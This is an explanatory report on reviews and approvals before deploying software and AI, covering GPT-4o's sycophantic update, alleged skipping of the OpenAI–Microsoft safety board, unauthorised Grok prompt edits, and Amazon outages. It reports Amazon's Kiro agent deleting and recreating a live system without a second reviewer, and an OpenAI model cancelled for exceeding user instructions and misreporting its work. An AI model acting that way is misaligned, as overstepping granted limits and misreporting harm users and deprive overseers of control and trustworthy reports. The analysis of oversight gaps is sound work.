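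At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law could find only general descriptions of the fixes and no independent verification of them. The following month, OpenAI included results from a sycophancy test in the GPT-5 system card, its public report on that model's safety tests. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the planned release of a new model in September 2026 after tests showed that it could go beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done. Findings about a model's behaviour can evidently now stop a launch at OpenAI, but in that case the company had test results. Its promise is harder to keep when the measurements look good and only the testers object.

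OpenAI has also faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drew users into manipulative conversations that worsened their mental health. Bizz Buzz reports that some cases ended in suicide. The faulty update was in use for only about five days, so a plaintiff who blames that update in particular would have to show that the harmful conversations took place during that time. OpenAI's statement that it had long discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o could matter more in court, because it also applies to earlier versions of the model.

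### The board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up

OpenAI at least involved its testers in April 2025. An earlier dispute is about whether people at OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, released models without consulting the review body they had created.

OpenAI and Microsoft established a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that any model that reached an agreed level of capability had to go to the board before its first release. It said that staff prepared detailed records for each review, including the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave, and that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

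Microsoft allegedly tested a version of GPT-4 in India without that review, though the evidence is thin. Windows Central relayed a report that Microsoft had released the test before the model's launch and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not shared this information. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central. In 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by its co-founder Elon Musk, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked a witness about complaints that the test had skipped the safety review, Business Insider reported.

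There is better evidence that Microsoft publicly tested its Bing chatbot in India in November 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* and Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* report the test and describe problems like those that later became notorious. This may have been the same test. OpenAI also warned Microsoft to go slowly, according to the headline of The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

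When Microsoft released the chatbot more widely in early 2023, it behaved so erratically in long conversations that the company limited each one to five turns. Microsoft told the British government that its experts had tested the product many times before this release, and listed the limit among its precautions. But Microsoft imposed the limit only after the trouble had started, and could have learned from the trial in India months earlier that the product needed one.

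People who used the chatbot in the India trial could receive a harmful answer as easily as any later customer. But a company may regard a small trial as preparation for a release and see no reason to consult a board, so a rule that requires review before "release" has to specify whether a public test counts.

The evidence about another model is stronger because it includes sworn testimony. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to Futurism. The court heard her recorded testimony in the second week of the trial, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Molo similarly contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review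 and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

If Murati's account is right, Altman's word was a poor substitute for a decision by the lawyers. He could have misunderstood them, and her answer does not show that he meant to deceive her. A written waiver, signed by the lawyer who had cleared the model, would have been a simple protection. It would have taken minutes to check, and if no lawyer had cleared the model, there would have been nobody to sign.

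Musk's lawyers had hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit organisations at $1,500 an hour. Asked to assume that Molo's version was true, he said that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, but his point does not depend on such knowledge, and it avoids outcome bias.

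The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a for-profit business, so the verdict does not establish whether anyone bypassed the safety board.

Review boards depend on other people to tell them what is about to happen. OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the safety board, had the same problem. Natasha McCauley, who resigned from it in November 2023, testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them. A review board can depend less on other people if technical controls prevent engineers from releasing a model until the board has recorded its approval.

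### The unauthorised changes to Grok

Early on 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day xAI blamed a change that someone had made to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the company's statement, reproduced by Gizmodo, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI required a review of prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the process "was circumvented" in this case.

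Changing a prompt requires no new training, so a few lines of text can alter a model's answers to everybody within minutes. That speed is why OpenAI also used a prompt change for its emergency repair on the Sunday night, and why a second person should read each change first. The review takes little time, although someone has to be available to do it at 3:15 a.m. in a real emergency.

xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). By May, therefore, it had a specific and recent warning that someone could alter the prompt without permission. This makes the second failure predictable even in the strict sense. Whatever xAI did after the first one, it had not closed the gap.

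xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. According to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*, it also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. The researcher DiResta thought this could be either a positive step or "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose when they had manually adjusted a model's behaviour and to keep records that others could audit.

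Publishing the prompts lets outsiders find a bad instruction, but usually only after it has taken effect. Outsiders also need to know that the published text is the one in use. xAI could show this with the sort of fingerprint that would have revealed Knight Capital's outdated server, provided that someone independent compared the fingerprints. The promised checks on employees are more important because they could stop a change before it takes effect. They would work best if the software blocked any edit that a second person had not approved, and if no one person could turn off that requirement.

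xAI did not disclose what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company's own statement is the main evidence that the change was unauthorised. Without a name or a published record of the edit, outsiders cannot tell whether a junior employee acted alone or somebody senior had asked for the change.

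The Decoder reported that xAI later reversed further changes to Grok's prompt after racist responses. Either reviewers had approved those changes and missed the problem, or somebody had bypassed them again. In January 2026 Grok drew international criticism when people used it to flood X with "undressed" images of women and sexualised images of what appeared to be minors, according to Business Today's *WEF Davos 2026* (2026). A review of prompt changes would not necessarily have prevented this, because the danger lay in what the image generator let users request. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* reported that Musk, testifying in his case against OpenAI, nonetheless contrasted Grok's safety record with ChatGPT's, citing the lawsuits over self-harm.

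### Why the remedies differ

| Case | What went wrong | Most useful remedy | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI heard its testers' doubts and launched anyway | A test for sycophancy before the decision | OpenAI admitted the error but named nobody |
| Model that skipped the safety board, on Murati's account | Altman wrongly told her that lawyers had waived the review | A waiver signed by the lawyers themselves | Altman faced questions in court, and the jury sided with him in the wider case |
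| Grok's prompt in May 2025 | Someone got round a required review | Software that blocks unapproved changes | xAI did not disclose who was responsible or what happened to them |

A remedy for one company's failure would have done little to prevent another's. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had completed the required checks, so it would still have gone out even if the company had blocked the release until every reviewer had finished. Better tests would not have helped xAI if the person who changed the prompt never submitted the change for testing.

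OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is the easiest of the three to defend. The people who made it weighed the evidence, though wrongly, and knew why they had set aside the testers' reports, so within a week the company could identify its mistake and change the rule that had allowed it. When someone bypasses a review, investigators have no such reasoning to examine and must first find out who made the change and why.

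## Amazon, 2025 to 2026: AI coding tools and the dispute over senior approval

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about two sets of failures at the company: the interruption of a cloud-computing tool in December 2025, and a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site that its engineers discussed at a meeting in March 2026. The newspaper linked both to AI coding tools and reported that senior engineers would have to approve some AI-assisted changes. Amazon blames mistakes by its staff and says there is no such rule. The newspaper relied on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon has published only short statements, so outsiders cannot fully check either account.

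A much larger outage in October 2025, which took down Reddit and Fortnite, belongs to neither set. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) attributes it to an error in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use.

### The cost tool in December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other businesses. In mid-December its Cost Explorer service, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate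 the environment".

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes this as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds servers and settings from a written template. This repair is common on test systems, which have no customers, but on a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

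The Financial Times had also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

### How an agent avoids the second person

Two separate controls normally limit what one engineer can do to a live system. In code review, a colleague reads an engineer's proposed change before it goes live. Permissions determine which actions an account can take, such as reading a file, restarting a server or deleting a database. AWS bundles permissions into "roles", which a person or a program can use.

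Code review covers changes to code, so it does not catch a command an engineer runs directly on a live system to delete something. Companies give some staff this access because someone has to be able to repair a broken service at any hour, and they rely on permissions to limit the damage.

An agent that uses an engineer's role can do everything the engineer can, because AWS's software checks whether the role allows a deletion, regardless of whether a person or a program sent the command. Kiro requests authorisation, but normally from the engineer who gave it the task, so a change can reach the live system without a second person reviewing the code. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions, and that AWS did not make peer review mandatory until after the incidents.

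The broad permissions Amazon cited explain why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro's default request for authorisation failed to prevent it. Either the engineer approved the deletion or Kiro never requested authorisation. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, which suggests the latter.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command. But companies give people permissions partly because they expect people to use them sensibly. An engineer may have permission to delete a live service for years and never consider doing so to fix a small fault. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that people act with an understanding of what they should not do, while an AI "will use whatever resources it has access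 to" in pursuing its goal. A role that is safe for an experienced engineer can be too broad for an agent acting on that engineer's behalf.

After the incident, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (production means live systems). How much this helps depends on what the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves an hour of access, an agent can still delete anything the role allows during that hour. If the reviewer has to approve the deletion itself, they have one line to read, and seeing "delete" next to the name of a live service would probably have been enough to make them stop it. Amazon could also give agents their own narrower role that lets them examine a live system and propose repairs but not delete anything.

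The same senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". That may be true, but the employee said it after they happened, so it does not meet the strict test for predictability. A record of an earlier, similar incident would meet it, but the published accounts do not establish whether the second disruption came before or after the one in China.

Quinn accused Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI product. "User error" is a vague phrase for what Amazon described. The user could be the engineer who ran Kiro, whoever configured the role, or one person who did both. If someone else configured the role, the engineer would be much like the workers in Elish's moral crumple zones, who take the blame for systems that other people designed.

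### The shopping site in March 2026

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail site in one week, the Financial Times reported. The worst, on Thursday 5 March, lasted about six hours, during which customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

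The following Tuesday, retail technology staff discussed the outages at a weekly meeting called This Week in Stores Tech. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the website's infrastructure, had told them by e-mail that the site's availability "has not been good recently". There are two accounts of what caused the outages. Amazon gave one in a post of 11 March. The other is from the Financial Times, as relayed by Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* and by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*.

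| Point in dispute | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | An internal note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a trend of incidents | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Cause | The note cited new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" | In the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki |
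| The note itself | Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting | The post does not mention a deletion |
| The meeting | Normally optional, but mandatory that week | A routine weekly review |
| New approval rule | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | No new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools |
| Job cuts | Several engineers said that layoffs had left them with more urgent incidents to handle | Disputes that the cuts increased disruptions |

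News outlets disagree about who revealed the deletion. Roytburg credits the Financial Times, which she says saw both versions of the note, while Tech Brew credits the broadcaster CNBC. Nobody has reported who removed the reference or why. Someone may have removed it to hide an embarrassing cause, or because they had looked into the incidents and found the first draft wrong.

Much of the remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if a human typed every line, so Amazon's statement that "none involved AI-written code" does not refute the note. The wiki incident fits the note's wording well. Amazon's post and the note also cover different periods, so both could be right. The post is about outages that occurred "over the course of a week", while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of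 2025.

Amazon's claim that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because the AI tool was at least part of how the mistake came about. Amazon reasons that its systems let one mistake spread further than it should have, which is a real fault and probably the more important one to fix. The outdated page could also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but that engineer might have noticed the page's date or an old server name, clues that an AI tool's confidently worded summary can leave out.

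One week of outages is too little evidence to show whether AI makes changes riskier. If AI tools played a part in a tenth of all changes and were no more likely to cause an outage than other methods, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of four outages involved them. To find out whether AI adds risk, Amazon would have to compare failures per thousand changes with and without AI over many months. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate", which is the right comparison but requires error rates for both AI and human code.

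### Whether the approval rule exists

Several outlets reported the senior-approval rule as fact. One was The Decoder, which noted in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* that Amazon already had ordinary code review. But Amazon told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported that Amazon did tighten its reviews in another way. Treadwell's organisation reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the most important retail systems, requiring engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. CNBC also reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

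A two-review rule for certain systems is compatible with Amazon's denial if it covered all changes to those systems, not only AI-assisted ones. Such a rule would still have put many AI-assisted changes through more human review than before. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the senior-approval rule and Amazon adopted the broader one instead, or perhaps the Financial Times mistook a proposal for a decision. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims but does not specify which. It is also unclear whether the two-review requirement outlasted the 90 days.

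The broader rule has the practical advantage of not depending on engineers to declare that they used AI. An engineer who types in a chatbot's answer by hand leaves no sign of it in the code. If declaring the use of AI means waiting for a senior colleague's approval, some engineers will be tempted not to mention it.

Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the known failures. A senior engineer might have recognised that the wiki's advice was out of date, but only if they knew that system, and a junior colleague who worked on it every day could have been a better reviewer. A rule about code changes would not have helped in December if Kiro acted directly on the live system. Extra reviews also take time, which was scarce if the engineers who complained about their workload were right.

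Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role nor*, reported in October that Amazon had also told its engineers that not every task needs AI. Its revised guidelines for engineers put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes*. These changes may remove one reason to give an agent a job unnecessarily, but they do not settle who must approve the agent's work.

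### Two outages in November 2026 that did not involve AI

Large systems also fail after routine changes made without AI. On 12 November 2026, Outlook e-mail and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world for almost 24 hours. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI, and that both happened when a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards did not detect or contain.

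Microsoft had checked its change. The fault came from a fix to the servers that direct traffic to its services. Microsoft released the fix in July, in stages over several weeks. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Under heavy load, however, the fix could make parts of the software wait for one another until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tended to run its load tests on older, weaker ones.

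Two other events exposed the fault. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the affected servers as part of normal operations. Nearly 14% of their capacity was already offline, so each remaining server was carrying about 16% more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived. As servers failed, the system sent their work to the others, which then failed too. More than 80% were unresponsive in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A barrier meant to confine such failures to one group of servers failed, and the usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old.

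IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that one consultancy put the total losses at about $7 billion. Another person reading the July fix might have missed the fault, but a load test on the newer machines would have had a better chance of finding it. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how it redistributes traffic. Like the exposure limit that Knight Capital lacked, these measures would reduce the damage from faults that reviewers miss.

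An FAA contractor was swapping copper lines for fibre at a remote site when a router it was replacing "started flooding other routers", according to the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy. The agency's backup communications ran on the same network. Officials did not connect the outage to the AI planning system that the FAA had expanded nationwide three days earlier. Roda's account does not establish whether anyone reviewed the router work beforehand. A reviewer could have found the problem with the backup by asking what would happen if the main network failed, without knowing anything about the new router.

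A Microsoft outage in January 2023 is a clearer case of a missing check. An engineer changing one router's address entered a command that made every router on the company's global network recalculate its routes at once, and for a time they could not forward traffic properly. The command behaves differently on different devices, and Microsoft admitted that it had not fully vetted it on the type of router involved, according to ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage*. Microsoft then blocked commands with such wide effects from running on those devices and required staff to follow its safe-change rules for all other commands. The block applies whether the command comes from an engineer or from an AI agent using the engineer's permissions.

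## What review costs, and when it is not worth it

The failures described so far are a reason to add another check, but they are not enough to show that it would be worthwhile. Review takes up a colleague's time and delays changes, most of which would have done no harm. Someone who opposes a rule like the senior approval reported at Amazon can accept that it would catch some faults and still object that, across thousands of releases, the lost time and delays would outweigh the benefit.

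The value of a check is:

p × d × L − c − D

Here p is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, d is the chance that the check finds it, and L is the loss avoided by finding it before deployment. The check costs c, and the delay costs D.

### A large release and a minor change

Every input in this table is an illustrative assumption except Knight Capital's loss of $460 million. Two of the assumptions are that a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour and that the delay costs nothing.

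| | Release that could lose $460 million | Minor change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Chance that the check finds it (d) | One half | One half |
| Loss avoided (L) | $460 million | $500 |
| Average saving (p × d × L) | $2,300 | $5 |
| Reviewer's time (c) | $100 for an hour | $25 for 15 minutes |
| Value of the check | $2,200 | −$20 |

The check on the large release is well worth doing, and would still be worth an hour if the chance of a fault were one in two million. But it would find a fault in only one release in 200,000. A firm that released software every day would wait more than 500 years, on average, for the check to catch anything, so a manager might understandably drop it.

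Most changes are more like the minor one. Reviewing 10,000 of them would cost $250,000 and save $50,000. It would also take 2,500 hours that the reviewers could have spent on dangerous changes.

Adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. If one person catches half the faults and a colleague working independently catches half of the rest, the colleague saves $1,150 on the large release, half as much as the first person. A colleague who relies on the same misleading report may save nothing. A nominal review, such as a signature after 1.2 seconds, is worth less than no review because it catches almost no faults (d is close to zero) and the organisation still pays for the time and the delay.

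Averages understate the case for checking the large release. A $460 million loss counts 920,000 times as much as a $500 one in an average, but it was worse than that for Knight because it nearly destroyed the firm.

### Why p and L are hard to know for a new system

For routine changes, an organisation can estimate p by counting how many past changes caused incidents. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, covered over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all the changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classed as major. Only 14% of the incidents affected customers, so roughly one change in 450 did. At a fault rate of 1.6%, a 15-minute review that catches half of the faults pays for itself only if the average incident costs more than about $3,100.

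A new kind of system has no such history, and a short trial reveals little about rare faults. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. p × d × L is 3,000 times as high at a failure rate of 3% as at 1 in 100,000. The short trial can't rule out either rate, so a manager who wants to skip the review can assume the lower one, and a colleague who wants the review can assume the higher one.

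The loss is just as hard to guess, because it depends on how far a fault spreads before somebody stops it. Before August 2012, the obvious guide for Knight was its accident the previous year, which cost nearly $7.5 million. With that figure for L, the average saving in the table falls from $2,300 to less than $40, and an hour's check looks like a waste of money. An automatic limit on exposure makes L smaller and easier to estimate, because the firm no longer has to imagine everything that could go wrong.

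The organisation doing this calculation may also leave out other people's losses. If Michigan's unemployment agency had counted only the effect on its own budget, it would have calculated a negative L, because false accusations brought in money.

### Whether approval boards prevent failures

The best-known evidence against formal approval is in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people by a research group at Google Cloud. Respondents reported how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how fast they recovered from failures and what share of their changes failed. The researchers used these answers to sort respondents into four groups, from "elite" to "low" performers.

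Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisations required an outside body, such as a change approval board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported one explanation of how it could make matters worse. When approval is slow, teams release less often and put more changes into each release, which makes each release riskier. If a release of 50 changes breaks something, engineers have to search through 50 possible causes.

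*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had already reported that outside approval "had no correlation with change fail rate" (quoted in DZone's *Change Control Doesn't Work*). Forsgren and Humble also worked on the 2019 survey, so the two results are not independent.

The survey recorded a correlation at one point in time, and causation could run the other way. Organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, as DORA observed, so teams in trouble would tend to have boards even if boards helped. The researchers also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, which favoured organisations already familiar with DORA's preferred methods. Low performers made up only 12% of the sample, or about 120 people. Two of the four performance measures are about speed, so a board that adds a week to every release lowers a team's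 ranking even if it prevents failures.

DORA's separate result on failures avoids this last problem, but the survey measured failures coarsely. Respondents chose among six ranges, the lowest being 0 to 15% of changes, so a board could have cut failures from 10% to 2% without changing a respondent's answer. Both of the FCA's failure rates, 1.6% and 3.8%, also fall within that lowest range, although the regulator defined failure slightly differently.

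The FCA also had reason to doubt the boards, because they approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some did not reject any in 2019. This is weak evidence on its own, since teams that expect questions may prepare more carefully or withdraw bad proposals. Emergency changes are stronger evidence against review. Firms rush or shorten some of the usual checks on them, yet only 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the average. But staff may have recorded some new faults under the incident they were already handling.

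Other results in the same review favour formal controls. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests that the quality of a process matters more than its formality.

DORA argues that review boards often fail because people far from a change may not understand its effects. But lawyers outside the Robodebt project saw its problem, which a programmer's teammate checking the code would probably have missed. DORA's evidence is therefore relevant to routine software changes, but is little help in deciding who should review the rule that a program applies.

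### Peer review, staged release and quick reversal

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* opposes having boards approve individual changes, but recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still developing it, with automated tests and monitoring to catch faults early. High-risk changes would get extra scrutiny. Boards would instead help teams coordinate and weigh large decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

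Saving human attention for high-risk changes makes sense if people can identify them. In the FCA's sample, firms classed fewer than 7% of changes as major, and these caused about 19% of the incidents. A firm that reviewed only its major changes would have missed the changes behind the other four-fifths of incidents. Those changes need a check that takes less effort than a board review, and automated tests take very little effort to run on every change once someone has written them.

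Releasing a change in stages, as Knight also did, is another inexpensive protection. A firm that watches the first users or machines for trouble can reverse a bad change before it reaches most people. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, and participants in its workshops stressed the need for well-tested plans to restore the old version.

Staged release reduces L in the formula. Suppose a fault would cost $100,000 if it reached everyone. If the firm releases to 1% of its users first, it has an 80% chance of noticing the fault after losing only $1,000, so the average loss from the fault falls to $20,800. If 2% of releases have such a fault and a reviewer would catch it half the time, reviewing each release beforehand saves an average of $208 instead of $1,000. A three-hour review costing $300 would therefore be worthwhile without staged release,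 but not with it.

Staged release only helps if the fault shows up in the early stages and someone is watching for it. Microsoft's faulty fix passed through every stage months before it brought down Outlook. The old version must also be safe to restore, which Knight's was not. And the reversal must happen before the damage grows too large. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost around $50 million even with a perfect reversal after five minutes.

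Some harm cannot be reversed. Restoring last week's software does not recover a leaked medical record or take back the dose that a faulty insulin pump has already delivered. A developer who publishes an AI model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Harm can also build up unnoticed. Michigan could switch off its automatic fraud findings, but people had already lost wages and tax refunds. For systems like these, review before deployment keeps most of its value.

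### When changes outnumber reviewers

Peer review requires enough programmers to review the proposed changes, and AI tools let the same number of programmers propose many more. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI increased what teams delivered but often reduced stability. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-written code.

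The most detailed account of what this does to reviewers is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

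If reviewers had no spare hours, they would have to cut the time they spent on each change to 1/2.09, or about 48%, of what it was to keep a queue from growing. A team that spends 40 hours a week reviewing 80 changes gives each one 30 minutes. With 167 changes a week, it can spend about 14 minutes on each, or keep to 30 minutes and fall behind by 87 changes a week. After ten weeks, the backlog would take nearly 11 weeks to clear even if nobody submitted anything new. The changes at this company also grew longer. Lines changed per developer rose about 2.4-fold, so the review time per line would have to fall to about 42% of what it was.

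Total pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Few reviewers seem to have responded by reviewing more thoroughly. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

The company also turned to automated review:

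| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The totals changed more than these percentages suggest because there were so many more pull requests. The number with written human comments rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The queue for a proper human review also remained slow. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that received one were finished within about 63 hours. That figure reached 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. A rule requiring more human approval would have added to that queue unless the company also freed people to review.

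### What flat revert rates show

Despite all this, the usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults and had then stopped, reverts should have risen within months. It also supports the case against more review. Either the human reviews the company skipped had been catching little that developers would later undo, or the automated reviews caught about as much. We cannot tell which from the study, because the company reduced human review while it expanded automated review. The merge rate is weaker evidence than the revert rate, since more lenient reviewers would also approve more changes.

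A flat failure rate can still mean more failures if developers make more changes. If 1% of changes fail, 1,000 changes bring 10 failures and 3,100 bring 31. Developers may also repair a fault with new code instead of undoing the old. He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with heavy use of AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old or new faults, but found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a fix soon after merging AI-written code. None of these figures would reflect undiscovered security holes.

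Revert rates are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. About 59,000 of the pull requests in the study carried the AI label. If AI doubled the chance of a ruinous fault from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the expected number of such faults in those changes would rise from about 0.6 to 1.2, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck. Flat revert rates are therefore a reasonable argument for less human review of minor changes, but not of changes where L could be enormous.

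### What waiting costs

When a system saves lives, the harm from delaying it can far outweigh the reviewer's time. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not. On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed giving large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its new standard for these systems, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

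The regulator had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports. On that estimate, a two-year delay would lead to at least 720 more deaths, spread over many years because only new cars have to comply.

The true cost could be lower. Twenty carmakers had fitted some form of emergency braking to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The new standard requires more, including the ability to avoid a collision with the car ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers may improve their systems without a deadline, or may have been unable to meet the original one. In the regulator's tests, 2025 models struggled at high speed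 and in low light. The regulator's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Land Line's *NHTSA* that the extra time would ensure the systems were "thoroughly tested, reliable, and trusted".

More testing can also save lives, because a car that brakes for no reason may cause a crash. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* defends delaying a similar rule for trucks. It cites Carrie Moore, a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan road when its emergency brakes activated falsely. Regulators were also investigating 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks. This evidence is not enough to show that early deployment in cars would do as much harm as waiting two years. Safety advocates called the car delay unnecessary.

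The figure of 360 lives is a forecast, but a British hospital has measured death rates from before and after it deployed a different system meant to save lives. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes software that alerted a rapid response team when a patient's vital signs became abnormal. Of 2,139 patients admitted before the system was in use, 173 died (8.1%), compared with 147 of 2,263 afterwards (6.5%). If the software caused the whole difference, going without it meant about one more death for every 63 patients. Because the researchers compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement.

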